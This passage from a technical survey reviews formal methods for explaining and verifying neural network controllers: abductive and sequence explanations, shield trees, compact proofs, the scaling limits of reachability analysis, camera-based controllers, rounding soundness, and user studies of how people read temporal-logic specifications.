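This takes one verifier call per input, or 39 for the InnoCube satellite's network, and each call can be slow. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, describes a binary search that tests inputs in groups and needs fewer calls when the explanation is small. InnoCube's torques are continuous numbers, so an engineer would first have to decide how much a torque can change and still count as the same action.

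Sometimes the verifier finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, so the algorithm has to hold the input fixed again to be safe. The final set is still sufficient, but it may include inputs that make no difference.

### Several correct answers

Suppose the same car has almost no gap, with v = 0.9, g = 0.02 and w = 0.5. Fixing v still guarantees braking, but so does fixing g and w together, because even at zero speed the score is −0.02 + 0.05 = 0.03. Neither g nor w is enough alone, so {v} and {g, w} are both abductive explanations. One engineer could report that the car braked because it was fast, and another that it braked because the gap was tiny and the road was wet, and both would have a proof.

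The algorithm returns only one of these sets, depending on the order in which it tries the inputs. If it tries v first, it frees v and ends with {g, w}. If it tries g or w first, it ends with {v}. Kolárik and colleagues note that the order affects both the size of the explanation and the time it takes to find, and that researchers often start with the inputs that seem least important.

An abductive explanation also supports fewer predictions than it seems to. The proof for {v} covers every gap and every road surface, but only at a speed of exactly 0.9. A controller that braked only above 0.89 would have the same explanation at this input, but it would not brake at 0.8. The set {v} doesn't distinguish that controller from the one being explained, so it can't describe the mechanism of either.

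Explanations that cover more inputs help with prediction. An interval explanation gives a range for each input. In the example, any speed above 0.5 guarantees braking, because 2v is then larger than the largest possible gap. A space explanation can also relate inputs to each other. For instance, 2v > g guarantees braking on any road, which is nearly the controller's whole rule. Kolárik and colleagues obtain such formulas with Craig interpolation, a technique that extracts a general condition from the proof that the output can't change. They warn that more general explanations are often harder to read. Their examples are also classifiers rather than controllers.

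Restricting the range, as VeriX does, has the opposite effect. If each input in the first braking example can move by only 0.1, the score can't fall below 1.02. The empty set is then sufficient, so the explanation no longer includes even speed. A report of an abductive explanation should therefore include the range.

These explanations are most useful alongside a safety map when they rule out a suspected cause. In one of the ACAS Xu collisions, for example, a jump in the intruder's bearing may have switched the advisory. Each network has five inputs, so five verifier calls would give an abductive explanation of the new advisory. If the explanation did not include the bearing, the network would have issued the same advisory at every bearing, so the jump could not have caused the switch. Otherwise, the jump would remain a possible cause and would still need testing.

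### Explaining a sequence of actions

A controller's next input depends on its last action, and explaining each action separately ignores that dependence. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) extends the definitions for single actions to sequences. An explanation of a k-step run is a set of input values, each from a particular step, that together force the controller to choose the same k actions. The proof has to cover only sequences that the system's rules allow.

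These rules can make an explanation much shorter. If a robot's target doesn't move, fixing the target's position at the first step also fixes it at every later step. If a robot turns 30 degrees and its distance sensors are 30 degrees apart, most of the new readings are the old ones shifted by one sensor.

Bassan and colleagues tested two systems, GridWorld and TurtleBot. In GridWorld, an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid to a target. Its network receives eight inputs (four obstacle readings and the coordinates of two positions), has two layers of eight neurons and chooses among four moves. TurtleBot is a wheeled robot whose network receives seven distance readings plus the angle and distance to the target, has two layers of 32 neurons and chooses to go forward, left or right. The researchers recorded 100 runs of each system, each 6 to 14 steps long. They explained each full run and every shorter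 run made up of its first steps.

They compared four ways of finding an explanation:

| Method | GridWorld: average time and size | TurtleBot: average time and size |
|---|---|---|
| Explain each step separately | 1 s, 34 values | 1 s, 24 values |
| Free values across the whole run at once | 304 s, 33 values | 1,084 s, 6 values |
| Free values one step at a time, using the system's rules | 1 s, 18 values | 764 s, 6 values |
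| Search for the smallest possible set | 39 s, 7 values | 267 s, 5 values |

The averages exclude runs that exceeded the time limit of three hours per step. Each method in the table solved more than 90 per cent of its cases.

The step-by-step method saves time by keeping all later inputs fixed while it works on the current step. With those inputs fixed, if freeing a value changes any action, it must change the current one first. The verifier therefore needs only one copy of the network per call, whereas checking the whole run at once requires a copy for every step.

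The search for the smallest sufficient set begins with contrastive explanations, which are sets of inputs that could change the action if all of them were free to vary. Every sufficient set must therefore contain at least one input from each contrastive explanation. For the car with almost no gap, the contrastive explanations are {v, g} and {v, w}, and the smallest set that contains an input from each is {v}. Over several steps, the program must also discard changes that the earlier steps make impossible.

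A minimal set, from which no value can be removed, is not always the smallest one. In GridWorld, freeing values across the whole run gave minimal sets that averaged 33 values, while the smallest sets averaged seven. An engineer given one of the larger sets might conclude that the controller had relied on far more information than it needed.

In one eight-step run, five of the 64 input values were enough to force the whole path. They were some of the agent's position values at the start and one sensor reading at the sixth step. Bassan and colleagues present this as a meaningful insight, and an engineer could use it to look for inputs that should affect the agent's moves but don't. If an obstacle reading in the direction of travel isn't among the values that force the path, the agent would have made the same move with any other reading that the rules allow. That would be worth investigating,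 and a map of safe starting states might not reveal it.

The researchers also tested two popular heuristic methods. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input, and SHAP uses game theory to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Each could select as many values as the formal explanation contained. For single steps, LIME's selection was sufficient in 15 per cent of GridWorld cases and 20 per cent of TurtleBot cases, while SHAP's was sufficient in 2 and 23 per cent respectively. For two or more steps, neither method exceeded 2.1 per cent.

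This is strong evidence that engineers should not treat a LIME or SHAP ranking as a list of sufficient inputs. The rankings may still be useful, because both methods estimate influence and neither was designed to find sufficient sets. The test was also strict, because a selection could contain no more inputs than the smallest sufficient set the researchers could find.

### Proving resistance to one mistake

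An engineer often worries about one wrong action more than the others. Wang and colleagues designed their "even if" explanations for this situation. Their program, ViTaX, takes an input and a dangerous alternative output, and ranks the input's features by how strongly a small change in each would affect the alternative's score. Then it looks for the longest run of features, starting from the top of the ranking, that can all vary at once by a chosen amount ε without the alternative winning. A binary search keeps this to about ten verifier calls for a thousand features.

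In the first braking example, the dangerous alternative is not braking, and the ranking is v, g, w. Let ε be 0.5. If only v changes, the lowest score is 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.03 = 0.33, so the car still brakes. If g changes as well, the score can fall to −0.17, so the car might not brake. ViTaX would therefore return {v}, meaning that the car brakes even if the speed differs by up to 0.5.

The abductive explanation was also {v}, but there v had to stay fixed while every other input varied, whereas here v is the only input that may vary. An engineer who sees only a highlighted input can't tell which guarantee applies.

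The same difference complicates Wang and colleagues' comparison with VeriX. On traffic signs, ViTaX returned 31 pixels on average in 47 seconds, and VeriX returned 765 in about 26 minutes. The speed-up is real, but the set sizes measure different things. A small VeriX set means a few pixels are enough to guarantee the decision, whereas a small ViTaX set can mean the network is fragile, because changing even a few more pixels might produce the dangerous output. Wang and colleagues treat an empty set as a warning sign.

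The results for larger image networks may be weaker than proofs, because they come from a different verifier, CP-Star, which is based on work on probabilistic robustness. The only example close to control is a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. For small changes in steering, the highlighted pixels lay near the centre of the immediate path, and for larger changes they lay further ahead. This gives an engineer some idea of what the network responds to in one image, but not of where the aircraft will go.

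### Explaining a shield instead of the network

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, don't explain the network at all. They explain its shield, a program that blocks any action whose risk of breaking a safety rule is too high. A shield is usually a large table of states and permitted actions, computed from a model of the environment, and people can read it little better than they can read a network. Rieder and colleagues replace the table with three levels of trees:

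- **How risky is this state?** A decision tree sorts states into safe (every action is allowed), critical (only some are), dangerous (every action is too risky) and unsafe (the rule is already broken).
- **Which actions are allowed?** Another tree answers this for the group of states that contains the current one.
- **What would a blocked action lead to?** A tree of possible futures shows how the rule could be broken even if the safest actions followed.

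In the paper's introductory example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The state is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres, and only braking is allowed because the distance is under 5 metres. If the vehicle kept its speed, it would reach position 5, and from there even braking would lead to an unsafe state within two steps. This is a good answer for an engineer who wants to know why an action was forbidden, because it contains a rule and a consequence.

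The trees are much smaller than the tables:

| Task | Size of shield table | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in risk tree | Average nodes in action tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane road, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three-lane road, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three-lane road, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

The trees reproduce the risk categories exactly, but they stay small partly because people supplied useful quantities for them to test, such as the distance that would remain if the car accelerated. Rieder and colleagues also measure explainability by the number of nodes. They ran no user study but list one as future work.

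The risk tree is a kind of safety map written as rules, so it is easier to use than a map of thousands of coloured cells. But it describes the task rather than the network, because whether a state is critical depends on what the vehicle and its surroundings can do, whichever network is driving. If the shield allows both braking and changing lane, none of the trees shows why the network changed lane. The rules also depend on the accuracy of the model behind them. On the three-lane road with variable speed, a few crashes occurred during training even with the shield on, and the researchers attribute them to inaccuracies in the model.

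### Looking inside the network

These explanations would be the same for any two networks with identical outputs. Researchers have to examine a particular network's neurons to find out how it produces an action.

*Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) uses a verifier to choose which states to examine. Its main example is a simulated taxi that must deliver passengers before its fuel runs out. A model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, confirmed that the taxi always completes its first job, passing through 12 states, and always completes two jobs, passing through 206. Gross and Spieker ran the network on each set of states and drew a graph whose nodes are neurons and whose links show how closely two neurons' activations are correlated. They then ranked the neurons with PageRank,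 an algorithm first used to rank web pages.

For finishing two jobs, the highest-ranked inputs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs completed. When the researchers cut the connections from these inputs, the probability of finishing two jobs fell from 1 to 0.25, which is consistent with choosing at random among the four possible destinations. For finishing one job, the highest-ranked inputs were the fuel level, one coordinate of the destination and the number of jobs completed. Cutting the connections from those inputs reduced the probability of finishing one job to zero.

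The cuts are better evidence than the graph, because they show that the network needs these inputs. But the paper doesn't report what happens after cutting low-ranked inputs, so it is unclear how much the ranking adds. With only 12 states along a single route, many quantities also rise or fall together. Fuel drops as the taxi drives, so any neuron whose activation changes steadily along the route will correlate with fuel level, even if the network doesn't use it to choose a direction.

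Gross and Spieker also grouped strongly linked neurons into communities. About 97 per cent of the grouping was the same for both properties, so they infer that the same regions of the network handle both. The grouping shows which neurons are active together, but not what they calculate. The verifier's guarantee covers the taxi's success in these states, not the interpretation of the graph.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* has a stricter test of whether someone understands a network, which is whether their understanding makes a proof shorter. For example, suppose we want to prove that the car brakes at v = 0.9 for every gap and wetness. If g and w can each take 64 values, a proof that treats the controller as a black box has to check all 4,096 combinations. Knowing that the score falls with g and rises with w reduces this to a single check, at g = 1 and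 w = 0.

The paper's networks are small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The researchers found that these networks give each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copy the number with the most weight. They wrote proofs that used different amounts of this knowledge and averaged the results over 151 networks:

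| Proof | Knowledge of the mechanism | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | none | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Intermediate | the network's separate paths, and which parts matter | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Short | more of the mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which gives the best guarantee and requires no understanding of the network. The intermediate proof is about four million times shorter, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they must assume the worst about every part of the network that the researchers can't explain, and these worst cases compound from one part to the next, as over-approximations do in a closed loop.

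A safety map is closer to the brute-force proof. Splitting cells until the bounds are tight enough takes computing time but no insight, so a complete map is not evidence that anyone understands the controller. A short proof that relies on a stated mechanism would be better evidence. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to judge how accurate and simple a proposed mechanism is.

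A short verification time alone is much weaker evidence. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) reports that verification time falls exponentially as control networks become more interpretable. But the study measures interpretability by a network's size and running time, so the result may mean only that small networks are quicker to verify.

Researchers have since written compact proofs for networks that do modular addition and similar algebra, and more detailed explanations again gave better guarantees. They wrote those proofs by hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this manual work as the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models.

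## How depth, dimension and model error limit the explanation

Most of the controllers described so far have a few inputs and a few hundred neurons. On much larger controllers, a verifier tends to run out of time or return bounds too loose to prove anything. The engineer then has a map with large unproved regions, and needs to know whether the network, the number of state variables, the camera or the verifier itself caused them.

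### Network size and time steps

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in their 2017 Reluplex paper that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. The difficulty is that each ReLU neuron can be on (positive input) or off, and every combination gives the network a different linear formula. The 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A verifier can usually rule out nearly all of them, because most neurons stay on or stay off throughout a small cell. Larger cells and deeper networks leave more neurons that could be either on or off.

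Listing every failing input is harder still. Marzari and colleagues report that exact enumeration took 6,352 seconds on a collision-avoidance task, while an approximate method called PREMAP found 90.8 per cent of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds. An engineer who wants to know where the failures cluster loses little by using the faster method. But a monitor that overrides the network only inside the listed regions would miss the remaining 9.2 per cent of the unsafe region.

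Methods that only compute bounds are faster, but their looseness compounds from layer to layer and from step to step. An engineer can recognise this when the computed set keeps widening while simulated trajectories from the same cell stay close together. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, call the gap "slackness" and measure it from the edge of the computed set to the nearest sampled state. Samples can miss the most extreme states, so this measure somewhat overstates the looseness.

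*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the properties to be verified allowed only one pixel to change. The control problems were much smaller. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, and a set of stability problems for a simulated drone has six inputs. The competition chose these problem sizes, and the tools did not necessarily solve every problem. Each problem also covers only a single pass through a network, even when the network includes a model of the physics, as it does for the drone.

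For closed loops the figures are lower. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, took three systems from the ARCH competition, which compares closed-loop verifiers, and trained a small, a medium and a large controller for each. Ordinary forward reachability, from one small box of starting states, took these times:

| System | State variables | Steps | Hidden layers, small to large | Time, small to large |
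|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 4 | 20 | 3 of 50 to 3 of 200 neurons | 2 to 3 seconds |
| Car | 4 | 50 | 1 of 250 to 1 of 1,000 | 22 to 49 minutes |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 10 | 3 of 32 to 3 of 128 | 116 to 120 minutes |

The large attitude controller has fewer neurons than the large cart controller but took over 2,000 times as long to analyse. Quadrupling the width of its layers made almost no difference. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to whether a proof is feasible, because the physics and the number of steps can matter far more. The medium attitude controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons, like the network on the InnoCube satellite. Analysing ten steps, which cover one second of simulated time, took 97 minutes, and one InnoCube experiment has about 900 steps.

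FABRIC works from both ends to shorten the calculation. It computes the reachable sets forwards for most of the steps, then works backwards from the forbidden states for the rest. If the forward sets avoid the forbidden states and the last one does not touch any of the backward sets, the system is safe. For the car, this was four to seven times faster than forward analysis alone. For the cart, it was about three times slower, because the problem was too easy for the extra work to save time.

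### State variables and what a flat map hides

Each of those times is for a single starting box, and a map requires many. The car's box measures 0.05 by 0.05 units in an operating area of 24 by 24, so covering the area would take 230,400 boxes for just one narrow range of headings and speeds. At the medium network's 19 minutes per box, the map would take more than eight years on the same computer.

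Larger boxes would help, but their number still multiplies with every state variable. Twenty divisions per axis give 400 boxes in two dimensions, 160,000 in four and 1.28 billion in seven, the number of state variables in the Earth–Mars transfer. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) used 100 divisions for each of a rover's three state variables and another 100 for time. Bounding the network's output at all 100 million grid points took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor. With three more state variables at the same resolution, it would take about 57 years.

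This limit appears when each cell is quick to verify but verification of the whole map never finishes. Splitting cells only where necessary, as Sydney Katz and colleagues did for VerticalCAS, can save a lot of work, but the number of cells still grows exponentially in the worst case.

The usual way out is to map only two variables. A **slice** fixes the remaining variables at chosen values, while a **projection** combines all their values into one colour. Take an invented car that drives towards a wall 10 metres ahead of its starting line and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs v²/10 metres to stop. A map that shows only its position could take any of these forms:

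| How the map treats speed | Positions coloured green |
|---|---|
| Slice at 0 m/s | below 10 m |
| Slice at 5 m/s | below 7.5 m |
| Projection: safe at some speed from 0 to 8 m/s | below 10 m |
| Projection: safe at every speed from 0 to 8 m/s | below 3.6 m |

A car at 5 metres is green in every map except the last, but it hits the wall if it is travelling at 8 metres per second. An engineer who doesn't know the speed can rely only on the map that requires safety at every speed, and that map makes the controller look much worse. If a plot has fewer axes than the system has state variables, its caption should explain how the remaining variables were handled.

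Lin and colleagues plot the rover's unsafe region at a heading of zero, so a rover at a green position could still be unsafe if it were facing an obstacle. Plots of reachable sets can also make a safe trajectory look unsafe. In the attitude problem, the forbidden set is a box in all six variables. A trajectory drawn in two of them can cross the outline of the box even though another variable keeps it outside.

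Leaving out a variable sometimes does no harm. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) studied a car keeping its lane on a straight road. They did not divide the position along the road, because neither the car's motion nor the requirement depends on that position.

### Controllers that see images

A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 numbers, too many for anyone to divide the network's inputs into cells. Another difficulty is that the property is about the vehicle's position, which the network never receives. Allowing each pixel to vary within a range doesn't solve the problem. Estornell and colleagues point out that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel, and ranges wide enough to allow for that would make the bounds useless. The verifier therefore needs a model of the images the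 camera could take in each state.

One option is to train that model. Sydney Katz and colleagues did this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a wing camera. They trained a generative network to produce an image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two numbers that stand for changes in the surroundings. They then joined the generator to the controller to form a single network with four inputs. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) uses the same system and describes a further simplification that reduced the images from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in grey.

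A proof for the joined network covers only the images that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to produce images of a wet runway, the proof doesn't cover wet runways. VNN-COMP 2026 includes a related problem, in which a second trained network estimates the distance to a vehicle in each generated image and the verifier checks that the estimate matches the requested distance. A proof would show that the two networks are consistent with each other, but not that the images look like a real road.

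Estornell and colleagues calculate the image from geometry instead of using a trained generator. They divide the scene into objects, such as the two arms of a simulated double pendulum, and work out how each one moves and turns with the state. This gives upper and lower bounds on every pixel, and they pass these bounds through the controller and the physics. For the double pendulum at 100 by 100 pixels, bounding the images took 26 seconds.

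These bounds are sound for the simulated images and remained useful for several time steps on three standard test problems. They loosened with time, and for the double pendulum they loosened faster at the highest resolution. The researchers trained a separate controller for each resolution, so they can't tell whether the larger images or less predictable behaviour caused this. The method also needs a scene that divides neatly into known objects, such as a pendulum on a plain background, so it probably wouldn't work for a street.

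Hsieh and colleagues replaced the camera and its network with a model an engineer can read. They divided the car's positions and headings into cells, collected at least 300 simulated images for each, and fitted a linear formula for the network's output there. For each cell, they then computed how far the output can stray from the formula with a guarantee that the car's tracking error will not grow from one step to the next. A program checker confirmed that these limits work with the actual control code.

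That proof applies to the rule, and the researchers could only use sampling to test whether the real network follows it. In some cells, over 90 per cent of the network's reports fell within the allowed distance, but few did in a band of cells that included the centre of the lane. The requirement caused this, because when the car is already centred, almost any mistake increases the error, so the allowed distance shrinks towards zero. When Hsieh and colleagues changed how they measured the error, the band moved, although the camera and the network were the same. An engineer who mistook the band for a weakness in the network's vision might needlessly collect thousands of extra images.

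Lin and colleagues simplify the camera even further, replacing it with limits on the errors in estimated position and heading. For aircraft taxiing, they measured the network's errors on test images from a flight simulator. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds from its starting state if every error stays within bounds that cover 99.68 per cent of those observed. A run uses many images, so it is more likely than a single image to include an error outside the bounds. If about 0.3 per cent of images produce such errors, independently of each other, at least one would occur in 6 per cent of runs at one image per second, and in nearly half of them at ten. The proof wouldn't cover those runs, although the aircraft might still stay on the runway.

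The same calculation gives the worst sequence of errors, which explains some failures well. A controller that reacts strongly to the aircraft's sideways position overcorrects when the estimate is wrong. One that reacts strongly to heading can let the aircraft drift off the runway while the estimates indicate that it is lined up. Lin and colleagues could then choose settings between these extremes that stayed safe when the bounds covered 99.7 per cent of the errors. The original controller did not stay safe under those bounds.

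### More frequent control, smaller maps

Steering more often usually improves control, since the controller can react sooner. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found that it had the opposite effect on the map. They divided the taxiing aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells and checked from which of them it was certain to stay on the runway:

| Steering updates | Cells reported safe |
|---|---|
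| 1 per second | 90% |
| 2 per second | 89% |
| 10 per second | 76% |
| 100 per second | 0% |
| Continuous, with a different method | 83–84% |

A controller that acts 100 times a second is almost continuous, so its real performance is very unlikely to fall from over 80 per cent to zero. The researchers attribute the apparent drop to the verifier's errors, which accumulate at every step.

In an invented example, an aircraft moves at 5 metres per second and points 2 degrees away from the centreline. The controller turns it back at 5 degrees per second. Each cell covers one degree of heading and 10 centimetres of position. With one update per second, the heading changes by 5 degrees per step, so the aircraft must leave its heading cell. With 100 updates per second, it turns by only 0.05 degrees per step and may stay in the same heading cell. It also moves outwards by about 2 millimetres per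 step, which can be enough to enter the next position cell.

The verifier tracks which cell the aircraft is in, but not its position within that cell. It therefore has to allow for the aircraft moving outward by a whole cell at every step and never turning back. After 100 steps, or one second, the modelled aircraft could be 10 metres from where it began. The real one would have drifted less than 4 centimetres before turning back.

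For continuous steering, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replaced the network in each cell with a linear formula and an error margin, so that a reachability program could follow the motion through a longer time step. They then used two neural network verifiers to check the margins. For about 80 per cent of the cells, the verifiers reached no answer, even when one was given 12 hours. In a few others, they found the network exceeded the margin by about 5 per cent. The researchers widened all the margins by 10 per cent, which reduced the safe area from 84 to 83 per cent of the cells. That figure is plausible but mostly unproved. The paper's text describes the remaining cells as unsafe, although one caption correctly describes them as undetermined. VNN-COMP 2026 still includes a set of these margin checks as a challenge for verifiers.

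The choice of verifier can also change a map. Lin and colleagues tested their own method and an established tool, NNV 2.0, on the same rover, network and obstacle, with the same limits on sensor error. NNV's unsafe regions were 1.9 to 3.2 times larger than theirs, and the ratio grew with the length of the run. This difference must come from the methods, but NNV's looseness may not explain all of it, because their method calculates its solution on a grid, which introduces numerical errors.

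A second tool can therefore expose imprecision in the first, as smaller cells can. Analysing several control steps together before returning to cells reduces the error, but each extra step adds a copy of the network to the calculation. Akinwande and colleagues analyse at most ten steps together.

### From the verified model to the deployed controller

Even if every cell is green, the guarantee applies only to the equations that the verifier used. Marzari and colleagues note that most methods assume the physics is known or closely approximated. Published tests often include very little disturbance. In Akinwande and colleagues' car problem, the acceleration can differ from the commanded value by at most 0.0001, and the attitude problem has no disturbance.

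Engineers can use recorded runs to detect a wrong model before anything fails. If a real vehicle starts in a proved cell and its measured path leaves the computed reachable sets by more than the sensor error, some assumption is false, even if the vehicle never comes near a forbidden state. To make this check, engineers need to keep the reachable sets as well as the map.

The standard remedy is to add a range of disturbances to the model, wide enough to contain the differences seen in the recordings. The proof then covers any combination of disturbances within that range. Random simulation is a poor substitute. Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with random position errors from each grid state of the rover problem and still missed many unsafe states that the worst-case calculation found. However, a wide range can leave much of the map unproved, as happened in the VerticalCAS analysis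 when it allowed more variation in the pilot's response. A range based on recordings also covers only the recorded conditions.

An operating rule can sometimes keep the disturbance small. In the dark, the error in the rover's position estimate grows by an assumed 0.1 metres per second in each direction, and switching on the headlights resets it to zero. Lin and colleagues calculated how long the rover could safely drive without lights from each state, then had it switch them on just in time. The guarantee is useful as long as the error grows no faster than assumed.

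The computer can also differ from the model. Verifiers are usually based on exact real-number arithmetic, whereas a deployed network rounds the result of every operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. A computer that keeps three significant digits calculates (1,000 + 1) − 1,000 as 0, but (1,000 − 1,000) + 1 as 1. Real processors keep many more digits but still make rounding errors of this kind, and parallel hardware may not add numbers in the same order every time.

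Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier can be sound for the exact network and still give a false guarantee for the deployed one. They also built image classifiers whose behaviour depended on the number format or the order of addition, and none of the verifiers they tested detected every one. They designed these classifiers to deceive, so the result matters most to an engineer who receives a network from someone else. In a network trained in good faith, rounding normally changes the output very little, and a guarantee is doubtful mainly when the result is close to its limit.

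Such borderline cases are common enough to have caused conflicting results in the verification competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove the property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026 the organisers began rerunning every counterexample with fixed software. A counterexample now counts as a refutation only if it breaks the original property exactly. If it breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't invalidate another tool's proof.

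Szász and colleagues suggest that a verifier could be sound in practice if the deployed computer always performs the same operations in the same order, and the verifier reproduces that order, precision and rounding. This is more realistic for a small controller on a single processor core than for a large network on a graphics processor. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a set number of decimal or binary places and so has a known limit on rounding error. Without either, an engineer can run the deployed code and the verified model on the same inputs and compare the largest difference between their outputs with the margin in the proof. This will probably catch ordinary rounding problems, but it only tests samples, so a network built to deceive could pass it.

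## Testing whether engineers understand verification results

A guarantee does not explain the controller to an engineer who misreads it, even if it holds for the deployed system. Researchers can measure how often people misread verification results by showing them one and asking questions with known answers. So far, they have mainly tested how well people understand counterexamples from conventional systems and the formulas that state properties.

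### Reading a specification

Engineers often write properties in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Many researchers call such formulas "interpretable" because every symbol has an exact meaning. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim. Three cited social-science research in support, but none built that research into its method, and none tested its formulas on people.

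Siu and colleagues quote a "simple case" from this literature. With its parts relabelled, it reads

(A and B) or (not A and C)

where

A = G[470, 491] (z < 1.69)
B = G[473, 490] (v_y ≥ 3.31)
C = F[473, 491] (y < 10.54)

G means "at every moment in this time range" and F means "at some moment in it". The formula means that if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, v_y must be at least 3.31 from 473 to 490. If z does not stay below 1.69, y must drop below 10.54 at least once between 473 and 491. The translation is not difficult, but the consequences are easy to miss. For example, if z touches 1.69 for a single moment, v_y can take any value.

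The experiment tested whether people notice such consequences. Its 62 participants were volunteers from the general public and people from formal-methods research groups. They looked at a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team must fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red opponents that never move. A specification limited the plans that blue could follow, and participants had to decide whether every permitted plan would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, that it was invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or that it was invalid because it permitted a losing plan.

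In an invented example, blue starts at home, and the specification requires it to be at the flag at some point in the first 20 steps and at home at some point in the first 30. The obvious plan, fetching the flag and returning home, satisfies the specification and wins. But blue already meets the second condition at the start, so walking to the flag and staying there also satisfies the specification. That plan loses, so the specification is invalid.

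Each participant answered 30 questions from a pool of 60. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among three answers would give 33 per cent, but half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have outscored the average participant, with about 50 per cent.

Participants leaned towards answering "valid". Most of their answers were right when the specification was valid, but most were wrong when it permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that some participants stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. In safety work, wrongly answering "valid" is the worse error because the engineer approves a rule that allows failures.

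The researchers showed the specifications as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. The hard part seems to be working out everything a rule permits.

Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score somewhat higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 who knew the field well were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The group is too small to rule out a slight difference, but there is no sign that an expert's confidence helps show whether their answer is right. The game was artificial and new to everyone, so engineers who review a system they know may do better. Siu and colleagues do not apply their figures directly to real-world validation.

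### Working through examples

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to raise these scores with active learning, in which people learn by doing. Their game was simpler, with one agent that had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of an opponent. But the specifications were longer, at 43 to 97 symbols instead of 17 to 49. Participants judged ten of them as valid or invalid.

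Two of the three groups had to draw example trajectories before answering. They needed three trajectories that satisfied the specification and ended in a win to answer "valid", but only one that satisfied it and ended in a loss to answer "invalid". For one of these groups, a program checked that the trajectories satisfied the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% ± 13 | 20 minutes |
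| Drawing, without feedback | 66% ± 16 | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with feedback | 67% ± 16 | 40 minutes |

Drawing took almost twice as long, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Of the 55 participants, four took part separately and thought aloud, and Hurley and colleagues excluded eight others who had given up. That left 13 to 15 people in each group, so the study could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points. The overall accuracy of 65 per cent is not directly comparable with the earlier 45 per cent, because these participants chose between two answers and would have averaged 50 per cent by guessing. Someone who knew three answers out of ten and guessed the rest would average 65 per cent.

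The drawings help explain the errors. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn trajectories that obeyed it. They understood the rule well enough to produce good examples, but three winning trajectories can't rule out a losing one. An engineer who relies on a few successful simulations makes the same mistake.

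One participant instead imagined a robot trying to get caught, which is roughly how a program searches for a counterexample. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could help by showing people edge cases, such as trajectories that only just satisfy a specification. A safety map could do the same by showing, for each cell, the simulated trajectory that gets closest to the limit.

### Misreadings that change the property

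Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, looked for the specific misunderstandings behind such errors. They studied linear temporal logic, which describes a sequence of steps and has no numerical time ranges. A first round with 90 students produced the questions. The researchers then tested 57 more students, 29 researchers who had used the logic before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The share of wrong answers depended heavily on the direction of translation:

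| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

People often miss that "x until y" in this logic requires y to happen eventually. About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 did so at least once when translating formulas into English. Suppose an engineer uses "until" to write that an aircraft holds its course until an intruder comes into range. The property then fails in every flight without an intruder, and the engineer may look for a fault in a controller that behaved correctly.

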